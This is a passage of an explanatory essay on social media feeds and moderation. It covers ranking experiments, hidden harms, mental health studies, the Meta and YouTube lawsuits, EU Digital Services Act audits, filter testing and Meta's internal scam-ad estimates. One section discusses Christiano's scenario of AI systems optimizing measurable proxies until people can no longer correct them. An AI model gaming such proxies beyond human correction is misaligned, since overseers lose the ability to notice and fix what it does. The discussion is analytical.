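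On 26 September 2024, *Science* published a letter criticising the study (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). The letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), points out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to its normal feed during the experiment, partly to reduce the reach of untrustworthy news after the vote. The comparison group's feed therefore contained less untrustworthy news than usual. In a separate dataset, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November, so 51 of the experiment's 91 days were affected.

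Guess and colleagues reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the normal feed's share by 24% throughout and left the chronological feed alone, then without them the normal feed would still have had less untrustworthy content, but only by about 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that replacing the normal feed with something other than a chronological one might have given different results, but that caveat doesn't cover a change to the normal feed itself halfway through.

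The criticism matters for every long experiment. Although the researchers had registered their plans in advance, the platform doesn't have to register its changes, and the timing of most of the 63 changes is still not public.

A further study from the same project appeared in July 2026. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes the design. Nearly 16,000 people volunteered, and for three months Meta removed from half of their feeds posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to such posts in those feeds fell by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes, which included belief in false claims and trust in the media, changed measurably on either platform.

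Rizoiu calls the study good science but warns against reading too much into it. It removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day, and it covered only sources that the fact-checkers had caught. With about 8,000 people in each half, it could reliably detect effects of about 0.044 standard deviations or more, or smaller ones if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers. Effects too small to detect might still matter across more than 200 million accounts.

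The result is also relevant to the Facebook ranking fault of 2021–22, which spread posts from the same sort of repeat offender. Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. A 30% rise from that level would add less than one post a day, so an experiment of this size would probably have found no effect of the fault on beliefs either. That reasoning does not extend to the most exposed 2.5% of users, because such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

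### Ranking experiments since 2025

Researchers have since found a way to test feeds without the platform's permission. Volunteers install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on screen. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used one on X for ten days and measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), polarisation rose when the extension moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up the feed and fell by about two points on a 100-point scale when it moved them down.

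In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, each person had either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that favoured constructive posts or one with added news from credible sources. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points, and an overall index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the 1.5-point drop equals about two and a half years of growth.

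The effect was small, and only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the apps, which a platform measuring only polarisation would have missed. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more a day on X.

Six months is long enough for most users to adjust to a new ranking, but Stray and colleagues couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or measure how post authors would respond. They expect a full launch to reduce polarisation further, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and authors would have reason to be more constructive. Facebook's experience in 2018 makes it plausible that authors would respond, though not necessarily in the way the designers intended.

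*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly gave active X users either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Moving from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

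The likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching back. The earlier experiments on Facebook took people off a ranked feed they had used for years, so finding no change in their attitudes after three months doesn't rule out that the ranking had already influenced them. Similarly, switching off a faulty ranking system wouldn't necessarily undo its effects.

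## Harms that nobody reports or traces to the feed

Even a long experiment can detect only the harms that somebody thought to measure. Some effects of a feed may be too gradual for anyone to notice. People may notice other effects but blame something else. For example, a teenager who sleeps badly because of the feed might blame exams. In both cases nobody files a report, and the company has little reason to look for the harm.

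### Fixing what people can see

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (Shlegeris, 2022) argued that if AI advances slowly, problems with its goals will show up early in ordinary commercial systems, and industry will work on them. In an online discussion of the same question that used Facebook's feed as an example, one participant expected the public to notice slightly misdirected AI because they use it every day. The participant wrote that most machine learning researchers already agree that the feed is built to get clicks in a way people are somewhat unhappy about, and that they know this largely from using it.

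Another participant replied that this account is incomplete. Unhappy users are bad for business, so the company keeps changing the feed until they stop complaining. It has no such reason to remove a harm that users can't see, such as a feed full of opinions they already hold, which looks fine to them. People outside an echo chamber can still see it, so the more worrying harms are those that nobody notices or that nobody connects with the feed. Fixing visible problems might even add to these harms. For example, if a platform fights misinformation by promoting official sources, and those sources are all wrong about the same thing, few people will be able to notice.

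*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a similar worry on a larger scale. Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, with the goals people care about, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well for measurable goals, and machine learning makes it much more powerful. For a while, people can notice when a measure goes wrong and choose a better one. Eventually, he argues, the systems become too complex for people to correct by reasoning, so people leave the corrections to trial and error too, which again optimizes for something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

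Christiano was writing about AI far more capable than a feed classifier. But a platform that judged its moderation by the number of complaints would have the same problem on a small scale, because it could lower that number by making complaints harder to file.

The argument about the feed has four premises:

1. When people can see a harm, they press the company until it fixes the harm or makes it less visible.
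2. Nobody presses the company over a harm that nobody sees, so that harm stays.
3. Feeds cause some harms that nobody sees.
4. Fixing visible harms sometimes creates hidden ones.

If all four are true, hidden harms will make up a growing share of the harms that remain, even if the feed isn't getting worse. Imagine a platform with 50 visible problems and 50 hidden ones. Each year it fixes half of the visible ones, and one fix in five creates a new problem, which is equally likely to be visible or hidden. After five years it has two or three visible problems and about 55 hidden ones. The hidden share has risen from 50% to 96%, but the total has fallen from 100 to 58.

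### Testing the premises

Public pressure is less effective than the argument assumes. Facebook's staff saw signs of problems with the 2018 ranking change within months, but the first partial fix took about two years. Meta allegedly ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters. Visible harms can last for years if fixing them is expensive or reduces engagement, so some of a platform's remaining problems will be visible.

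Hidden harms are sometimes noticed. Political parties and publishers saw what the 2018 change was doing to public posts, though outsiders can't see how somebody feels after an hour of scrolling. Companies sometimes look for such effects themselves. According to The Wall Street Journal, Mark Zuckerberg said the 2018 change was meant to improve users' well-being, partly by reducing the time they spent passively consuming professional content. The company also had a commercial motive, but it was at least claiming to address a problem that few users would have reported.

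The same episode shows that a fix can create a new problem, though that problem was visible within a year. In a 2019 essay on how recommender systems (software that chooses items for people, such as posts in a feed) could serve users better, Vendrov and Nixon describe one that would be harder to spot. A feed that filters out posts likely to make people angry would also hide posts that make them angry for good reason, such as news that a government failed to prepare for a hurricane. Users would feel calmer and might never learn what they had missed.

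The premise that feeds cause hidden harms at all is the hardest to test. A harm is no longer hidden once someone identifies it, and people who believe in hidden harms can always say that examples are lacking because the harms are hidden.

A lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a feature is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a new feature has a 20% chance of causing a visible harm, a 20% chance of causing a hidden one and a 60% chance of being harmless. Visible harms lead to complaints 95% of the time, and hidden ones never do. If a year passes without complaints, the chance of a visible harm falls to about 1%, but the chance of a hidden one rises to about 25%.

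To test the claim, researchers have to name the outcomes in advance. They might choose 40 things that users don't complain to platforms about, such as sleep or time spent with friends, and compare them between users with the current ranking and a long-term holdout group. If the ranking had no effect, about two of the 40 would still differ by chance at the usual 5% level. Ten differences would be good evidence of hidden effects, provided the outcomes weren't all measures of much the same thing. If only two differed, the ranking probably wouldn't have large effects on most of the 40. Some of the differences might be improvements. Companies have no more reason to remove harms they can't see than benefits they can't see, and the argument is no basis for estimating which are more common.

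### The sceptics' case

Vendrov and Nixon originally wrote in their essay that recommender systems were extremely addictive and had hard-to-measure side effects, including damage to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". They credited the point to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had commented on the essay.

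Their estimate of the damage also depended heavily on guesswork. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of use per year. They assumed that better recommendations would improve this time by 1%, and so put the loss at the equivalent of a million years of healthy life per year. They said the true figure could be a hundred times larger or smaller.

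Shah checked the four sources the essay gave for its list of harms. Two were news articles, and one was about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones, so email could be the cause as much as the feed. Elsewhere he pointed out that many of the supposed problems predate recommender systems. He also argued that when a company changes its ranking after an outcry, this may show only that the outcry worked. He was more persuaded by the explanation that people now see bad behaviour picked from hundreds of millions of strangers instead of thousands, so the other side can look worse even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

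Shah was equally unconvinced that feeds were harmless. Someone replied that companies spend billions to keep people on their apps, and that this was reason enough for concern. Shah accepted it as a reason to investigate but not as evidence of harm. Others thought some changes, such as ranking posts by what users value on reflection, would be good whether or not feeds were doing damage. Shah doubted this, and suggested that if users could ask for posts in plain language, many would ask for examples of how terrible their opponents are.

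Researchers have since gathered some of the data he wanted. The experiments on X and other platforms showed that ranking can change how people feel about their political opponents, though usually by only a point or two on a 100-point scale.

### What happens to mental health with and without social media

Researchers have studied the effect of social media on young people's mental health more than almost any other suspected harm, so it is a good test of whether anyone can trace a slow harm to its source. Heavy users are slightly unhappier on average, but this simple comparison doesn't settle much, because unhappy teenagers may also spend more time on their phones.

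Facebook's early rollout allows a better comparison, because the site opened to US colleges one group at a time from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used a national survey of student health to compare colleges that had just gained access with colleges still waiting. If mental health would otherwise have followed the same trend at both, any extra decline at the colleges with access must come from Facebook. They found an extra decline about a fifth as large as the one people experience when they lose their jobs. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

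Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that randomly assigned Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections or to carry on as usual. Those who left felt slightly better and spent more time with friends and family, but knew less about the news. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger experiments from the academic project with Meta around the 2020 election, one with about 20,000 Facebook users and the other with about 15,600 Instagram users. Both compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week.

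Ferguson (2024) is more sceptical. He pooled 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* and found no average effect distinguishable from zero.

| Evidence | Comparison | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges with Facebook and colleges without it | 0.085 worse with Facebook |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Four weeks off Facebook and normal use | 0.09 better off Facebook |
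| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Six weeks off Facebook and one week off | 0.060 better with six weeks |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Six weeks off Instagram and one week off | 0.041 better with six weeks |
| Ferguson | Average of 27 experiments | About 0.09 worse with social media, but could be zero |

Ferguson's average is about the same size as the effects other researchers report as evidence of harm. He disagrees with them mainly about how certain the effect is and whether it is large enough to matter. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe social media has seriously harmed teenagers, objected that his average mixed very short breaks with longer ones. People may miss an app for the first few days and feel better only later.

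Another sceptical analysis, *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019), examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. The results of such surveys depend on choices such as which questions to combine and which characteristics to adjust for, so the researchers ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. If half of the teenagers were heavy users and half were light users, 0.4% would correspond to a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups, which is larger than any of the effects in the table. The surveys can't show how much of such a gap technology caused.

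An effect of this size is too small for anyone to notice in daily life but can still affect many people. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 students, 100 have symptoms severe enough to need help. If everyone's mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, that number would rise to about 116. Nobody could tell which 16 students would otherwise not have needed help, and the number could easily vary by that much from year to year.

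A small average effect could also conceal serious harm to a few people. An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that one user in 20 feels worse by 1.2 standard deviations and the rest feel no different. In the 2020 experiments, the benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to go mainly to women under 25, though the researchers called this analysis exploratory. All of these experiments studied college students and adults, so they provide no direct evidence about adolescents.

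### The study that Meta stopped

Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. The public learned about it five years later from court filings by US school districts that were suing Meta. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes a finding from internal documents that people who left Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". According to the filings, Meta then ended the research without publishing the results. The school districts allege in their suit, as quoted by Fast Company, that "Meta lied to Congress about what it knew".

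Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). He said the flaw was "expectation effects". People who believe that Facebook is bad for them expect to feel better without it, and may say that they do. According to Stone's account in LegalReader, the study began with a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome this problem, and ended because they couldn't. He said the results didn't show "anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

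The objection is reasonable, because people who leave Facebook know they have left, and the effects are small enough that expectations could account for all of them. If 12% of participants rated themselves half a standard deviation happier because they expected to be, the average would rise by 0.06 standard deviations, which matches the Facebook result from the 2020 election project. But the objection applies to every deactivation experiment, and it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. Some participants may even have expected to feel worse without their accounts.

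Expectations are less likely to explain the college results. Few students in 2004 had heard that Facebook might make them depressed, and they were answering a general health survey unrelated to the site. Both kinds of study find harm of a similar size, which makes it harder to dismiss the deactivation results as expectation alone.

Stone's explanation also doesn't account for Meta's silence about the pilot. Meta could have published the results and stated their limitations, or handed the problem to outside researchers. It did let academics publish similar experiments from the election project, but those results didn't appear until 2025.

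### What the trials have decided

Courts have to decide cases while researchers still disagree. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict on an individual's claim that social media had damaged her mental health. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and developed anxiety and depression from the age of ten, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*.

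Her case shows how hard it is to attribute one person's illness to an app. The defence questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and blamed alleged verbal and physical abuse by her parents, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta argued that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. No experiment could show what Kaley's childhood would have been like without Instagram.

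After more than eight days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had caused her substantial harm. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The award totaled $6 million, half of it punitive. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed, and YouTube later did too (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

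The verdict is weak evidence about social media in general, because a civil jury decides which side's account of one case is more likely, and lawyers don't choose test cases at random. The 70% was the jurors' judgement, not a scientific estimate, of how to divide the blame between the two companies still on trial after Snap and TikTok settled.

More than 3,300 similar lawsuits are pending in California's state courts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026), but by early November 2026 no other had reached a verdict. The next two plaintiffs chosen for trial settled with some of the companies and dropped their claims against the rest. Snap, the last defendant in a trial of two teenagers' claims, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The first school district due for trial, in rural Kentucky, also settled, for $27 million.

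The largest agreement came in August, when Meta settled with nearly every state. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gave the $17 billion figure announced that day. Cyprus Mail later put the total at up to $18 billion over ten years, of which $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar deals. Meta also agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. If outside researchers can study those limits, they may learn more from them than from the payments.

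Settlements also keep evidence from the public. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that a company that settles avoids having its executives testify and its internal documents revealed in court. Without the school districts' lawsuit, outsiders might still not know about Project Mercury.

The biggest penalty so far didn't depend on proving harm to anyone's health. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading people about privacy and content moderation, in a case about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook data. The jury had counted over 43 million violations of consumer protection law, so the penalty is roughly $580 per violation. Meta's lawyer objected that jurors hadn't found that any New Mexican saw the misleading statements "or was harmed by them", according to Daily Sabah's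 *Meta ordered to pay $25B over Facebook privacy deception*. Meta plans to appeal. If the penalty stands, states will have good reason to sue over companies' statements about moderation, because misleading statements are much easier to prove than moderation's effects on people.

The addiction lawsuits, by contrast, provide little evidence about moderation. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post, so plaintiffs have focused on design. The two teenagers in the November case blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Even if they had won, the verdict wouldn't have shown whether a better classifier would have protected them.

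### Why attribution is still unsettled

Causes are hard to identify partly because many things affect young people's mental health, and several of them changed during the same years. Teenagers got smartphones, slept less and spent less time together in person. If two possible causes rise together across a whole country, researchers can't separate their effects using national depression rates alone. One of these changes may also lead to another. If social media harms teenagers by keeping them awake, researchers who adjust for sleep will remove some of the effect they are trying to measure.

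The effect also depends on what people would do instead. A speaker in a discussion published by Sentinel suggests that someone who gave up short videos might watch television for seven hours a day, so the net harm is unclear. Deactivation experiments measure the difference between social media and whatever each person replaces it with, such as a walk or another app.

Most surveys measure social media use badly because they ask people how many hours they spend on it, and people remember poorly. Suppose the true correlation between use and poor mental health is 0.15, but reported hours have a correlation of only 0.4 with actual hours. If the reporting errors are random, researchers will find a correlation of about 0.06 (0.15 × 0.4), and use will seem to explain 0.4% of the variation instead of about 2%. Hours are also a crude measure, because an hour of messages from friends counts the same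 as an hour of videos about dieting. Social media companies have much more detailed records, but outside researchers can seldom get them.

Researchers also have hardly anyone left to compare users with. A teenager without an account still goes to school with people who have one, and may feel left out. An experiment that takes one teenager off Instagram measures the effect of leaving while everyone else stays, so it can't show what would happen if the whole school left. The college study came closer to measuring that because whole colleges gained access together, but researchers no longer have that opportunity.

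Even good evidence that a platform does harm may not show which part of the platform causes it. All the colleges in the rollout study had access to Facebook before the company introduced the News Feed in September 2006, so the ranked feed and its AI moderation can't explain why students' mental health first got worse. Today's harm could have the same cause as in 2004, or the feed could have added to it. Researchers also can't always separate the effects of the software from those of its users. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that people and algorithms adapt to each other, so it may be a mistake to ask whether Twitter is negative because of its users or because of its ranking.

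Harm from a single moderation fault would be even harder to attribute. Suppose that leaving Facebook improves mental health by 0.06 standard deviations, and that a fault in the feed does a tenth as much harm for as long as it lasts. A mental health survey would need about 436,000 people in each group to reliably detect that difference of 0.006 standard deviations. The two deactivation experiments of 2020, among the largest of their kind, had about 35,000 participants in total.

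## What outside auditors, regulators and researchers can find

Platforms can observe their own feeds better than anyone else, but they don't always look for faults, and they publish only some of what they find. Outsiders' findings depend mainly on what they can observe.

| Who checks | What they observe | What they could find | What they usually can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance auditors | Internal records and samples of decisions | Missing procedures, late replies, wrongly calculated figures | Harm that no legal duty or benchmark covers |
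| Researchers | Public posts and ads, published statistics | Violating posts that stayed up, large changes in enforcement | Demotion, or how many people saw a deleted post |
| Testers | How the system treats posts or accounts they create | Kinds of post that get past a filter | How common such posts are in real feeds |

Regulators can use all of this evidence and can also demand a company's documents.

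### The annual audit in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire and pay for an independent auditor at least once a year (Article 37; Google, 2025). Each year these platforms must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content (Article 34), and take measures against those risks (Article 35). The European Commission enforces the rules for these platforms, while national authorities supervise smaller ones (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

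The auditor rates each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 audits from the second round. Only 6% of the ratings were negative, but 19 of the 23 services got a negative overall opinion. This is unsurprising, because a platform with 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all. The ratings for individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

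Auditors are good at finding procedural failures. Platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. For this duty, 43% of the ratings were negative. An auditor can check it from records of when each message was sent, but it is harder to check whether the decision was right.

### What the auditors of X and Meta declined to judge

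BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the ten months to 30 June 2025. Its 75 requirements divide as follows:

| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Positive or positive with comments | 51 |
| BDO assessed only the design, because X reported no relevant cases | 14 |
| BDO gave no judgement, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |

The ten requirements that BDO didn't judge include assessing and reducing systemic risks, processing reports of illegal content, keeping a public library of ads and giving researchers access to public data. These are the parts of the audit most likely to reveal a moderation failure. BDO explained that it lacked the documents behind the Commission's investigations. It therefore gave a negative overall opinion, which would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

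One of the 14 requirements without cases is to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X reported no such case in ten months, so BDO didn't test whether the procedure works. X may have suspended such users under its own rules instead.

X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had been less cautious. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI gave X negative ratings on systemic risk while the Commission was already investigating the company. X then hired BDO, although most platforms kept their auditors. X may have switched for reasons other than the ratings. FTI's audit shows that an auditor can reach a conclusion during an investigation.

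KPMG reports that the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion in the second round, again because of the number of investigations. The audits therefore gave the least assurance about some of the platforms that most worried the Commission.

Platforms also influence the standard that auditors apply. BDO says X is responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks, and warns that different acceptable benchmarks can give materially different results. For example, a platform that typically takes three days to answer a report would pass if its benchmark for a "timely" answer were a week, but fail if it were 24 hours. Auditors' standards also vary. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight audits of a duty concerning influencers' advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and some tested it more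 rigorously than others.

When auditors examine ranking, they mainly check what the platform discloses. A platform must explain in plain language the main factors that determine what people see, and must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. No platform in KPMG's comparison got a negative rating for these duties, though many gave too little detail about how they weight each factor. Facebook's 2018 ranking change might well have passed such an audit, because the company had announced what it intended to favour.

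Auditors who check individual decisions can also miss local failures. If 1% of decisions are in a particular language, a random sample of 60 decisions (an illustrative number) has a 55% chance of including none in that language.

Platforms began publishing the third round of audits in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. The documents do contain some firm judgements, such as the one on Pornhub, which again refused to verify ages across its site and argued that doing so would push people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

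The platforms' own risk assessments can be less direct. X is under investigation over sexual images generated by its chatbot, Grok. In its assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images made elsewhere. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether that was all the AI-generated videos, so nobody can calculate how many TikTok missed.

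### What a reported error rate means

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by official EU language. These figures could help reveal languages in which moderation works poorly. But according to KPMG, auditors found that some platforms hadn't published the breakdown and some reports lacked accuracy and error rates altogether.

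"Accuracy" can also mean several things. The platform in the first section's table has a million posts and takes 9,475 actions, 4,975 of them wrongful. Suppose 2% of the wronged authors appeal and all of them win:

| Definition of accuracy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all posts handled correctly | 994,525 ÷ 1,000,000 | 99.45% |
| Share of actions not reversed on appeal | 9,375 ÷ 9,475 | 98.9% |
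| Share of actions that were correct | 4,500 ÷ 9,475 | About 47% |

An auditor could confirm any of these figures as correctly calculated. None of them measures how often people see violating posts.

TikTok's reports show why the definition matters. In the second half of 2025, automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If both percentages apply to all 112 million removals, TikTok didn't confirm about 2.5 million automated removals as accurate. A year earlier it had reported 99.1% accuracy, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The implied error rate rose from 0.9% to 2.4%, but this doesn't show that TikTok's moderation got worse, because the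 later report included comments for the first time and TikTok may also have changed its definition.

In 2022, before the act required audits, Meta had the accounting firm EY assess the metrics in its enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly according to its stated criteria. Outsiders would otherwise have had to trust Meta's calculations.

But the Facebook ranking fault was active in that same quarter, and the prevalence figures could have been calculated correctly without showing it. Auditors can confirm that a company calculated a figure as described without checking whether the figure measures harm.

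### What researchers can see

Researchers can study enforcement without the platform's help through the Transparency Database, where platforms must file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision that restricts a user's content. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The drop is consistent with Meta's decision to raise its thresholds, but it doesn't show how many more violating posts people saw.

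The published data also contain errors. According to KPMG, auditors found duplicate statements and others that never reached the database. Since July 2025 platforms have had to use a common format for their separate transparency reports, and the first reports in that format were due in February 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, 2026). The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records that platforms and regulators were still discussing data quality and inconsistencies that December.

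Researchers need the posts themselves to study what people see. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give them access to public data, but the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had not given adequate access, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). In the 2025 audits, no platform received a negative rating on data access. KPMG attributes the lack of assurance partly to limited testing and partly to the investigations.

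In August 2024, Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts in real time. The Commission's case over the lack of such a tool was still open at the end of November 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*.

The act also lets approved researchers request non-public data, which could include how many people saw a post. BDO had no such requests to examine at X because the detailed rules for them took effect after the audit period. If platforms comply, researchers may eventually be able to study demotion and exposure directly.

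Ad libraries have already helped uncover nine months of illegal ads on Meta's apps. In November 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, welcomed the Commission's plan for guidelines on how platforms should structure these libraries. One aim of the guidelines is to make independent checks easier.

### What regulators have done

By early December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the act and had several cases open:

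| Company | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ad library and other transparency duties | Fined €120 million, December 2025 |
| Temu | Risk assessment | Fined €200 million, May 2026 |
| AliExpress | Illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products | Fined €550 million |
| Temu | Measures against illegal products | Preliminary finding |
| Meta | Reporting and appeals | Case closed, with commitments |
| Meta | Scam ads | Preliminary finding, 3 December 2026 |
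| Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding, October 2025 |

Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* covers the first two fines but omits AliExpress. Scott and Jahangir report the third.

A regulator with access to internal records can find problems that a test of the classifier wouldn't. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the Commission's finding that the shopping site's moderation system seemed to check mainly a listing's information and its compliance with Temu's terms, rather than the product's safety. The system could therefore apply those terms correctly and still let dangerous toys through. The Commission also found that Temu hadn't increased its number of human moderators in line with its number of listings.

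But investigations are slow. The Commission opened its case on Meta's scam ads in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission also asked for evidence on 4 December 2026 on how well the act is working, and hopes to finish that evaluation by November 2027.

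### What a small test can prove

Testers don't need to wait for data access. Suppose they submit 20 posts that clearly break a rule, and 16 get past the filter. A standard formula for the 95% interval, where p is the share that passed and n is the number of posts, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 16 of 20 such posts get through, the estimated range for the true rate is about 58% to 92%. Even at the lower end, more than half would get through, so 20 posts are enough to show a fault.

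It takes far more posts to show that a filter works. If none of 300 test posts gets through, the true rate could still be 1%, because a filter that lets through 1% would stop all 300 about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If people upload ten million such posts a year (an illustrative number), a 1% failure rate would affect 100,000 of them. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to check about 3,000 posts and find no failures.

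Testers also need a large sample to compare how well a filter works in different languages. If it misses 10% of violations in one language and 20% in another, they need about 200 violating posts in each to detect the difference reliably.

These calculations assume that the posts are independent and typical of the kind being tested. Twenty versions of one sentence are more like one or two tests, because a filter that misses the first version will probably miss the rest. Platforms may also screen new accounts more strictly, so testing from one could make the filter look better than it is for established accounts. For some harms, such as child abuse imagery, testers can't legally or ethically create the posts.

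Neither test measures how common violations are in real feeds, which depends on how often people upload such posts and how widely the ranking spreads them. A filter that misses 80% of a kind of post uploaded ten times a year lets through eight posts, while one that misses 1% of a kind uploaded a million times a year lets through 10,000.

Outsiders can also test how a platform responds to reports. Consumer groups found that Meta rejected nearly 43% of their reports of illegal ads, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. In the Tech Transparency Project's investigation of child abuse imagery, Meta rejected 57% of reports (73 of 129). Both figures are good evidence that Meta's review of reports often fails, but neither is an error rate for all reports, because campaigners chose which ads to report.

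### What Meta knew about scam ads

Sometimes the company has already measured a problem that outsiders are trying to estimate. In November 2025, Reuters published findings from internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* summarises them:

- Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.
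- Safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.
- Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from "high-risk" ads, such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure.
- It expected fines of about $1 billion over scam ads.
- In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.

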